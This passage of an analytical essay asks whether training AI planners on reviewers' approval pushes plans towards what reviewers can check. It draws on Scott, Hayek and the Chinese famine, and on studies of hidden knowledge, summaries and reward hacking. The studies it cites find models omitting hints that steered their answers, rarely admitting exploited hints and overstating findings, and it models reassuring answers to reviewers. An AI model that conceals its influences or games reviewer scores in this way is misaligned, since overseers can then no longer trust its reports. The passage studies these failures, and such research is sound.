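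They also warn that the result will leave things out. A statistical model trained to do well on average gives up some accuracy in rare situations, and it may not signal when it is in one. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at grouping public comments on a proposed policy into common themes but poor at picking out the unexpected comment, which may be the most valuable. This gives reason to expect a model to do worse on unusual comments than on ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that the model would miss more than an official who has to read 4,000 comments in a few days.

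Being able to read records with little effort helps the planner more than the reviewer. If the planner has read all the records but the reviewer still sees three pages, the simplification now happens when the planner writes the plan.

She can ask questions about those three pages, which is harder to do with a land survey. Leaders in Beijing could ask questions too. In 1959 a few local officials reported grain shortages, and the central government told them to find a solution. Months later they replied that the problem was under control, although the famine had got worse. National leaders also toured the provinces, but local officials staged what they saw. The leaders finally learned the truth from outside the chain of reporting. After news of mass deaths in Xinyang reached Mao in late 1960, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they found. A few months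 later Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home district in Hunan and realised how false the figures were.

A reviewer has some advantages over Mao. She can ask the planner the same thing fifty times in different words, or ask another model that had no part in writing the plan, and nobody will lose a job over the answer. But she has to think of the question, and if developers also train the planner on how satisfied reviewers are with its answers, reassuring answers will become more common for the same reason reassuring plans do.

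Approval can be withdrawn later, and the end of the famine suggests that even a very late withdrawal can do a lot of good. In 1961 the central government cut its grain demands, started importing food and sent millions of workers back to the countryside. Deaths fell from about 10 million to about 2 million, even though the villages had less food left than at any other time in the period. The health authority could bring back three reception desks within a month if patients started to disappear. It would find it harder to recover the smallest building once a developer had turned it into flats, and foresters with an eighty-year rotation had to wait most of a lifetime to learn that anything was wrong.

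The largest difference is political. Two of Scott's four conditions for disaster, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist it, have no obvious counterpart in an English town. The Chinese press printed only successes, and officials who saw Mao purge his defence minister for criticising the Leap had good reason to keep quiet. The town has a local newspaper, an elected council and patients who can register with another doctor. Even in Tanzania, Scott thinks that farmers limited the damage by fleeing, smuggling and stalling. So the comparison doesn't suggest that approving AI plans for clinics will lead to anything like a famine. The plausible result is a worse health service than the town could have had. The town may put up little resistance to that, because the people who would need an isolation room in the next epidemic don't yet know they will need one and are unlikely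 to organise.

### Hayek, tomatoes and the choice of cases

DeLong accepts nearly all of Scott's case against central planning but complains that economists had heard it before. From the 1930s Friedrich Hayek had argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in often contradictory pieces scattered among separate people, and that no planning board could collect it. DeLong thinks Scott played down his debt to Hayek because he was afraid of being taken for a free-market libertarian.

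Hayek's remedy is prices, which let people use local knowledge that nobody has described. When flour becomes more expensive, a baker uses less of it without having to know there was a drought. Fan and colleagues make a related point about China, where the government had closed the private grain markets, so no sudden rise in prices could reveal the famine. The health authority has the same difficulty on a small scale, because nobody in the town buys or sells the option of using a spare room in an epidemic.

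Scott also holds that large companies destroy practical knowledge much as states do, a claim DeLong calls "undemonstrated". DeLong argues that firms that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail and lose their customers to firms that value skill. New skills also keep appearing, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a barcode. People gladly gave up some old skills, such as darning stockings, and they buy tasteless machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap.

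Competition could improve AI planning. If several companies sell planners and health authorities compare how the plans turned out, a company whose planner ignores receptionists should lose business. But if the authorities compare only the plans, the company best at getting plans approved will win the business.

DeLong also asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than English farming, where systematic experiments with crop rotation and soil nutrients had produced a system that was both profitable and sustainable. His question points to a weakness in Scott's method, because a collection of failures can show how simplification does harm but not how often. Suppose governments tried 1,000 schemes to make something legible and 50 ended badly. A book about ten of those 50 would read much the same if 900 had ended badly instead. To find out whether legibility raises the risk, we would also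 need to know how often things went wrong in places that governments left alone.

### The benefits of being legible

Some political scientists have tried to measure legibility across many countries, including the successful ones. Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, start from Scott's observation that states and villages care about different information. People need their exact age to vote, enrol at school or draw a pension, but where they rarely deal with the state, many don't know it. They tend to give the census-taker a round number, so recorded ages cluster at numbers ending in 0 and 5. Less clustering suggests the state is more present in daily life.

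Lee and Zhang applied this measure to taxes and public services in 2017. According to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, an anonymous set of study notes on that paper, they used 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. On their index of bunching, which runs from 0 to 90, Canada scored 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan about 46 in 1973. In a comparison of up to 111 countries, more legible populations had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school, after allowing for income, democracy, population density and terrain. For Kenya, a rise of one standard deviation in legibility was associated with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

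According to the notes, Lee and Zhang regard this as suggestive rather than causal. The literacy result probably deserves the most caution. People who have been to school are better at working out their own age, so good schools could produce an accurate census rather than the other way round. Land registers show a similar pattern. Broadstreet's *State capacity* describes research in which countries that already had registers when they became democratic later provided better public goods.

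There is also experimental evidence, although it concerns taxes rather than services. Okunogbe's *Becoming Legible to the State* reports a randomised trial in Liberia that added the owner's name and a photograph of the property to some tax notices. This raised the share of owners who paid from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only if the notice also stated the penalties for not paying. Identifying owners helped the tax office when it had some power to act on the information. *The Limits of Information Capacity*, a study of the land survey Napoleon began in France, argues in its 2026 abstract that when national politics is unstable, legibility may raise revenue only locally.

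Better central information can also protect against false reports from below. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), which studies colonial Mexico, argues that rulers who know little about a region's tax base tend to leave local elites in charge, and that better information helps rulers monitor those elites. A ministry that surveys the fields itself, for example, is harder to deceive about the harvest. Scott's worry about legibility and the worry about upward reporting therefore sometimes lead to opposite recommendations, which makes it harder to use both as arguments against AI planners.

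In the clinics, a six-day wait is better for patients than a nine-day wait, and it is good that a reviewer can check the length of the wait. A shift towards checkable features does harm only if the plan gives up something worth more. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, takes a similar view of states, arguing that legibility makes policies easier to implement but that too much of it may weaken a government's legitimacy and ability to adapt.

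### Scott among writers on AI

A guest on Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode* recalls that many people in the software industry know Scott through online essays by Venkatesh Rao and Scott Alexander. Most of these people seem to have taken the book as a warning. In *Portals not enclosures or an ode to legibility*, the investment firm Amplify Partners objects that legibility has had a bad reputation among technologists for more than a decade.

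The critic Rob Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, thinks AI companies have a lot in common with Scott's high modernists. The companies want customers to believe that a model can replace local people's knowledge. He quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who describes algorithms imposing "abridged maps" of the world on people who have no way to challenge them. Scott claims that the planners of Tanzania's villages were following a picture of what modern farming should look like, and Horning sees the same taste for visual order in AI-generated images. An attractive table in an AI-written plan is a fairly obvious parallel. But Horning doubts that AI will eliminate local knowledge. He expects people to develop new informal know-how to make the systems appear to work, with the heaviest burden falling on those whom the data represent worst.

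In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier warn more broadly that people are coming to see the world through the formats in which computers store information, and may stop caring about whatever is too messy to fit.

On the other side, Farrell and Shalizi discuss a 2025 paper in which Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the limits on human attention that force bureaucracies to simplify. A single system might handle every task, or many agents might apply the same dispassionate reasoning to each case. The three accept that a state run this way could be harder to understand and worse for individual liberty. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made a related argument about companies. He argues that an order from the chief executive loses something at each layer of management,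 and he expects AI agents to carry it out directly.

Farrell and Shalizi aren't persuaded. They argue that much of officials' work is weighing aims that have no common measure, such as war production and civilian needs, and that optimisation can't settle how much one is worth against the other. They also expect Chinese officials who now manipulate economic statistics to manipulate the documents that an AI system reads when it writes reports about those officials.

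Most of these writers put AI in the position Scott gave the state, observing a population or sending it instructions. Approval training raises the question of what an AI system passes upwards to a person. Farrell and Shalizi come closest to this, but in their example people mislead the AI. So the dispute over Scott and AI mostly doesn't address this question, and someone could agree with either side and still be unsure whether approval makes plans worse.

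### A hypothesis and its conditions

The comparison does give us something to test. If approval training does push plans towards what reviewers can check, the Chinese case suggests that the push will be stronger when:

1. the reviewer learns about the situation only from the planner;
2. developers reward the planner's answers to questions in the same way as its plans;
3. the harm appears long after approval, or in something that nobody records.

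An experimenter could change each of these separately. For example, a reviewer who also receives a page from the receptionist should be less likely to prefer the full merger, and a planner trained on that reviewer's scores should propose it less often. The list omits coercion because coercion mainly affects how much damage a bad plan does once somebody has approved it.

We can't tell from history whether the effect occurs in AI systems. Officials in Henan faced ruin if they reported a poor harvest, while a language model goes through many small adjustments, usually limited by the drift penalty. These differences could make the effect weaker than it was in China, or remove it. We couldn't predict its size from the harvest figures in any case, since provinces under the same leader in the same year exaggerated by 13 to 308 percent.

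## What a planner can know and fail to write down

Something can be missing from a plan even if nobody has trained the planner to leave it out. Suppose a council asks an AI planner how to reduce flooding in a valley. The planner has learned four things that matter to the decision, and none of them gets through to the reviewer:

1. Nobody can put it into words. The planner has learned from recordings to recognise the sound of a sluice gate that is about to jam, but no description of the sound would let anyone else recognise it.
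2. The planner can put it into words, but the reviewer can't check it. Farmers upstream will probably stop clearing their ditches once the council takes over the drains. Nobody will know for years whether this is right, and the council has asked for claims with evidence behind them.
3. The reviewer could check it, but it doesn't fit. One of the valley's 140 culverts (the pipes that carry streams under roads) has a cracked lining. An inspector could confirm this in an hour, but the council wants a two-page plan.
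4. It would fit, and the reviewer could check it, but it lowers the score. The cheapest scheme floods the school playing field about twice a year, and reviewers tend to mark down plans that mention this sort of thing.

Only the playing field is missing because of approval. A planner that no reviewer had ever scored could still leave out the other three, and so could a human engineer. Each omission should respond to a different change:

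| Why it is missing | What should bring it back |
|---|---|
| There are no words for it | Examples or a demonstration |
| The reviewer can't check it | An expert, a site visit or a longer wait |
| It doesn't fit | More pages |
| It lowers the score | Training on different scores |

Developers can easily give a finished planner more pages, but to show that approval is the cause, they would have to compare copies of the same model. They could keep one copy from before approval training, train a second on reviewers' scores, and train a third on the same plans with the scores randomly shuffled. The third copy would get as much training as the second but learn nothing about what reviewers like. Each copy would then write two-page plans for the same valley. If the playing field appeared in 40 out of 100 plans from the original, 38 from the copy trained on shuffled scores and 12 from the copy trained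 on real scores, approval would account for a drop of about 26 plans.

Training can change why a planner leaves something out. If reviewers give no credit for claims they can't check, the planner will learn to drop the claim about the ditches. If they prefer short plans, it will learn to write two pages even when nobody has set a limit. In the comparison, both would correctly count as effects of approval, although the remedy for the ditches might be a better-equipped reviewer.

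### Tacit knowledge

The sound of the gate is an example of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. People can do many things they can't describe, such as staying upright on a bicycle. Polanyi also made the stronger claim that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on tacit knowledge, quotes this remark alongside a version by the sociologist Harry Collins, who prefers to say that strings of symbols have no meaning until somebody interprets them. On either version, even a very detailed plan depends on readers knowing a good deal that it doesn't contain.

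Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, argues that the term covers three different things:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort. It stays unsaid because of how they relate to one another. They may not know how to explain it, or, as the blog Commoncog points out in a summary of Collins, they may not want to.
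- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as with balancing on a bicycle or hitting a tennis backhand.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one person in it. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, explains that Collins compares the connected brains in a society to the neurones in one brain, and regards individuals as parasites on the shared knowledge. Knowing how bluntly to complain at a parish meeting is probably of this sort.

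Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was concerned with something more ordinary, the particular circumstances of time and place. He thought that practically everybody has some advantage over everyone else here, because they know something about their own situation that others don't. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. The shipper could easily say which steamer has room this week, so this isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. The difficulty is that there are a great many such facts and they soon go out of date. (Scott's metis includes some of this as well as skills that are truly hard to describe.)

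### Whether a model's knowledge can be tacit

An AI planner has none of Hayek's local facts unless somebody supplies them. Once the harbour office types in the list of half-empty steamers, the planner has those facts as text, and they are no longer tacit.

Many omissions fit Collins's relational sense of "tacit." The planner could describe the flooded playing field, but the reviewer didn't know to ask about it. Since one good question would elicit this knowledge, it seems clearer to call it "unstated" and keep "tacit" for knowledge that is hard to put into words.

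A language model has no body, so it can't have somatic knowledge in the literal sense. Recognising the sound of the gate is a fairly close equivalent, though. That ability depends on millions of numbers inside the network, and printing them out wouldn't help an engineer standing beside the gate. But knowledge that is impossible to describe can still be easy to pass on to another machine. Developers can copy the whole network in a few minutes, whereas nobody can copy a cyclist's sense of balance.

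It is hardest to decide whether a model has collective knowledge. A model is trained on an enormous amount of a society's writing, and it may have picked up much that the writers never stated as a rule. But if Collins is right that people hold such knowledge only by taking part in a society, a model trained on last year's text is at best using a record of it.

A consideration can be tacit for an AI system if the system can use it but can't put it into words. But most of what researchers have tested in language models can be put into words, because it consists of facts with names or reasons that fit in a sentence.

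### Systemic effects

A systemic effect is a consequence that comes from interactions among the parts of a plan, or builds up over time, rather than from any single item. A planner may be able to describe such an effect, but a reviewer who goes through the plan item by item has no reason to look for it.

Interactions are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the worst storm sends 7 cubic metres of water a second down a stream, and the culvert under the main road can carry 10. Under the plan, the council would pave a field, which raises the flow to 9, and replace the culvert with a cheaper pipe that carries 8. Either change alone is safe, because the old culvert can carry 9 and the new pipe can carry 7. If the council does both, the worst storm floods the road, because the flow of 9 is more than the new pipe can carry.

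Other effects accumulate. If the council keeps the old culvert and doesn't pave the field, it can save money by not clearing out the silt this year, which reduces the culvert's capacity by only 0.4 cubic metres a second. A reviewer could reasonably approve this saving every year. After eight years the culvert carries 6.8 cubic metres a second, and the next big storm floods the road, although no single decision was much of a mistake.

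The planner could explain either effect in one sentence, but checking for such effects takes a lot of work. A plan with 20 measures has 190 pairs that might interact, and 1,140 groups of three. A rubric that scores each measure separately would give full marks to both the paving and the pipe. Systemic effects are therefore likely to be left out because reviewers can't check them or because there isn't room, even before approval training makes any difference.

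### Knowing, using and reporting

Knowing a fact, using it to choose a plan and reporting it are separate, so evidence about one doesn't show whether the planner did the others. A planner may know that paving a field sends more water downstream, yet propose the same scheme it would have proposed without knowing. It may add a pond because of the paving and never mention the connection. It could also write a convincing paragraph about paving that played no part in its choice.

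Researchers test what a planner knows by asking it questions or by looking for traces of the answer in the network's internal activity. They test whether it uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether its choice changes. To find out what it reports, they only need to read its text. Nearly all the studies below compare two of these three, and none follows a single consideration through all three in a real plan.

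### Facts that models hold and don't produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models know more facts than they state. They put about 1,700 questions to three small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The answers were hard to guess, such as the author of a book or the company behind a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

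They then formed every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, gave each answer a score, and measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's outward behaviour, such as the probability that it gives that answer, or that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer is correct. If K is clearly higher for the probe than for any outward score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

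One question was who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models, Gemma 2, gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. The example has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs using the model's own probabilities, in five using the "True" question, and in all eight using the probe. The model never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

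The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than the best outward K, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

This compares what the models know with what they report, and it leaves open whether they would have used these facts to choose anything. It also shows an omission that none of the four reasons explains. The model failed to come up with "Volvo Buses", even though the answer is two words long, easy to say and easy to check, and would have earned full marks. Anyone testing for an effect of approval has to rule out this kind of failure too, for example by asking each copy of the planner directly about the playing field. Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare their models with versions from before approval training, so their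 results can't show whether that training hid anything.

Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time. Its scores for the words "yes" and "no" still leaned slightly less towards yes when the conclusion was invalid. For a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, these scores ranked the valid one higher 89 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for an internal probe. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and showing it four worked examples had about the same effect.

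A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because moving a cut-off doesn't change how answers rank. But another objection from Villuri and colleagues might explain it. Where models write their answers freely, ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better, so a probe may owe some of its success to those features. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) adds that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is drawing on its memory, not whether its answer is true, so probes have trouble with mistakes that the model recalls in the same way as facts.

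Later work avoided probes and covered much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

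Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested, but couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

Part of the benefit comes from having more time to compute. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy on one set of 1,000 questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Real reasoning helped more, mostly because the model first recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When those facts were wrong, the answer was more likely to be wrong too. A council that wants to hear about the playing field should probably let the planner reason at length before it writes, though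 the planner may also recall things that aren't true.

### Influences that go unmentioned

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models report the hints they use. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. Young also reports that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

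Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models mentioned an influential hint between about 40 and 90 percent of the time, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These rates are approximate; in a related comparison, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

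Many current models first write out private reasoning and then an answer for the user, and a reviewer may see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
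| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of responses with the words in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from about 20 percent for one model to 95 percent for another. The method may explain some of this gap between reasoning and answers. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning but not in a short answer. A short answer also has less room for explanations. Even so, one model never used any of the words in 819 answers, although they appeared in its reasoning 93 percent of the time.

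If models had learned to leave out whatever makes an answer look bad, we would expect them to hide a leaked answer more often than a professor's advice. They did. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 63 percent of cases with unethically obtained information, and in 39 percent of cases with a professor's advice. But the figure was highest, at 72 percent, for hints that encouraged a model to stick to its previous answer, which isn't obviously shameful. Young suggests, only as a hypothesis, that training causes the gap. Testing this would require something like the three copies of the flood planner.

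Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to call a model's account of its reasoning false because it leaves out a hint. Any explanation of a large network has to leave out a lot, so the account may only be incomplete. They had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90 percent by 16 attempts for one model but stayed below 50 percent for two others. When the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference for these three models.

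The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions the hint with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that mentions the professor in only 13 percent of its attempts has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. The automated judge was also poor, since only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. The contrast between hints is more useful than the totals, because it suggests that models can readily talk about some influences and hardly ever talk about others, however many attempts they get.

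Zaman and Srivastava also tested reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint but that never mentioned the hint. They gave this reasoning to models along with the original question, without the hint. In many of the tests, the reasoning still pushed the models towards the hinted answer. So an influence can shape the written argument without appearing in it, and a reviewer who finds the argument sound would have no way of noticing the influence.

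### What summaries lose

A test of approval also needs some idea of how much goes missing in ordinary summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader than it was:

- a claim about particular participants becomes a claim about a whole group;
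- a result in the past tense moves into the present;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

For example, one study found that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek broadened the claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. All these models date from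 early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

The models had the full text in front of them, so this study measures only reporting. Lack of space explains some of the loss, since a phrase like "over 26 weeks in young people" takes up room in a short summary. But changing "was" to "is" saves almost no space, and the experts wrote briefly without making the claims broader.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the summaries make broad claims because people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they didn't test this. Claude models were an exception, as their summaries didn't differ significantly in breadth from the original texts, even though Anthropic also trains Claude on preferences. So approval training doesn't always produce overgeneralised summaries, although particular raters or instructions might.

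### Chess concepts without words

A reviewer may be able to use a consideration that nobody can put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found a way to make this possible in chess. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Its training rewarded it for winning, not for gaining a reviewer's approval.

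Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the program's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers, z. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for another list of numbers, v, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries were smallest in total, which leaves most of them at zero.

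To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if the earlier version improved on positions it hadn't seen. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and a check for ideas already present in human games removed about a quarter of the rest.

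Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or a written explanation for any concept. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

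One concept included a plan that depends on an interaction much like the one between the field and the pipe. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so the detour isn't the wasted move it looks like. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses the game if the pawn hasn't moved.

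The experiment was small and had no control group. The grandmasters may partly have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and the later puzzles may have been easier. It is still good evidence that experts can learn concepts from a machine even when nobody has managed to describe those concepts. The researchers offered rough descriptions of a few, but warned that the descriptions might be incomplete.

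Finding a concept inside the program doesn't prove that the program uses it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested this for chess concepts that people had already named. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's internal activity towards one of these concepts, the program solved more of the puzzles that required that concept. This is direct evidence of use, which the studies of hidden facts lack. The evidence is weaker for the new concepts, because it rests on differences between the lines AlphaZero preferred and the ones it rejected.

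Before studying the solutions, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, and one of them later described part of a plan as "not natural". The puzzles came from unusually difficult positions, so the grandmasters would disagree with AlphaZero less in ordinary games. Still, if developers had trained the program on grandmasters' opinions of its moves, it would probably have played fewer moves like these. AlphaZero learned to play them because its training included enough games to show that they won. But a council gets only one try at a decision like the one about the clinics, and few reviewers have as much time as the grandmasters spent on a few dozen puzzles.

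## When optimising a partial score reduces what it leaves out

Even if a planner understands something its reviewer can't check, the plan still has to allocate part of the budget to it. Training on the reviewer's scores can reduce that share, leave it unchanged or even increase it. A very small example shows most of these outcomes.

### Dividing £10 million

Suppose a flood plan divides £10 million between pumps, x, and the upkeep of ditches, y. Each extra million does less good than the one before, so let the plan's true value be

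value = √x + √y

The reviewer can look up what a pump does but sees only part of what the ditches are worth. If λ is the visible share, the reviewer's score is

score = √x + λ√y

This score is highest when y = λ²x, because at that point moving a little money in either direction no longer raises it. A planner trained hard enough would therefore propose these plans:

| Visible share λ | Pumps x | Ditches y | True value |
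|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

When the reviewer sees half the value of the ditches, funding for the ditches falls by 60 percent, but the plan loses only about 5 percent of its true value. The plan loses 29 percent when the reviewer sees none of the ditches' value.

Suppose the reviewer instead counts x + 0.9y, giving one point for each million spent on pumps and 0.9 for each million spent on ditches. The ditches get nearly full credit, but y still falls to zero because each million moved from the ditches to the pumps, including the last, gains a tenth of a point. The true value is 3.16 again, so this reviewer gets a worse plan than one who sees only half of what the ditches are worth.

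The form of the score therefore matters as well as its coverage. With √y in the score, the next pound for the ditches adds more credit when they have less money, so the planner never cuts them off completely unless λ is zero. A fixed rate per million doesn't prevent this, but a cap would help. If the reviewer gave no more than 5 points for pumps, the planner would gain nothing by spending a sixth million on them, and the plan would return to an even split.

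The ditches are protected because the first bit of effort spent on them has an unlimited rate of return, a property economists call the Inada condition. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use this condition to distinguish goods that an AI system neglects from goods it abandons. In their model, the system acts on a mixture of the reviewer's score and the developer's real aims, which it has partly absorbed. If the two have equal weight, a planner whose reviewer can't see any of the ditches' value will still propose £8 million and £2 million, the same split as if half their value were visible.

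Wang and Huang prove that the system always puts less effort than is ideal into whatever the evaluation misses, a result they call inevitable. But they assume that effort spent on one good improves only that good. They also compare the system's plan with the ideal one, and a plan can fall short of the ideal while still improving on what the developer had before.

The starting point makes a big difference to that second comparison. Suppose an untrained planner gives the ditches too much, and developers then train it on a score that covers only the pumps:

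| Pumps, ditches | Score √x | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8, 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises all the way down the table. The true value rises at first, then falls back to where it began, and then drops well below that. For the first £3 million, optimising the score improves the plan, even though the score leaves out the ditches completely.

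The valley can also gain overall even if spending on ditches falls. If the old plan spent £3 million each on pumps and ditches and wasted the other £4 million, its value was 3.46, and spending £8 million on pumps and £2 million on ditches would be a clear improvement. If the crews who service the pumps clear the ditches on the way, spending more on pumps may improve both.

### Choosing the best of 100 plans

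Developers can also apply pressure without any training, by having a planner write 100 plans and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The winner then scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on average. Suppose also that the plans have some hidden quality, such as the state of the ditches, which is normally distributed too and has a correlation ρ with the score. In standard deviations,

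expected hidden quality of the winner = 2.5 × ρ

The hidden quality falls by 0.75 if the correlation is −0.3, stays level if it is zero, and rises by 0.75 if it is +0.3. Selection alone therefore harms the ditches only when plans with better scores tend to have worse ditches.

Whether a plan's score correlates positively or negatively with the qualities it leaves out probably depends on which plans are competing. Among rough drafts, a more careful plan is likely to be better at everything, including things the reviewer never looks at. When polished plans already spend the whole budget, spending more on one item, such as the pumps, means spending less on another.

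Even a negative correlation needn't make the whole plan worse. If the true value is the score plus w times the hidden quality, the winner's expected gain is

gain = 2.5 × (1 + ρw)

With ρ = −0.3 and w = 1, the plan still gains 1.75 overall. It gets worse only if w is above about 3.3, meaning that a standard deviation of hidden quality matters more than three times as much as a standard deviation of score.

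Adding candidate plans slowly makes the effect larger, but never turns a gain into a loss. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the approximation that the best of N scores grows in proportion to √(2 ln N), and that the real gain is a fixed share of that best score. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the expected top score from 2.5 to about 3.9. At a correlation of −0.3, it raises the loss from 0.75 to about 1.16.

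*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a more general condition for normal distributions. If true value varies more across plans than the reviewer's error does, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the true value, however the two are correlated. The selected plans are all good, although the score gradually stops showing which of them is best.

These results assume a fixed set of plans. Training changes which plans the planner writes, so a correlation that held among the old plans may not hold among the new ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about measurable stand-ins in general, but adds that this doesn't mean all of them become harmful or that stronger optimisation always does damage.

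### When harm is guaranteed

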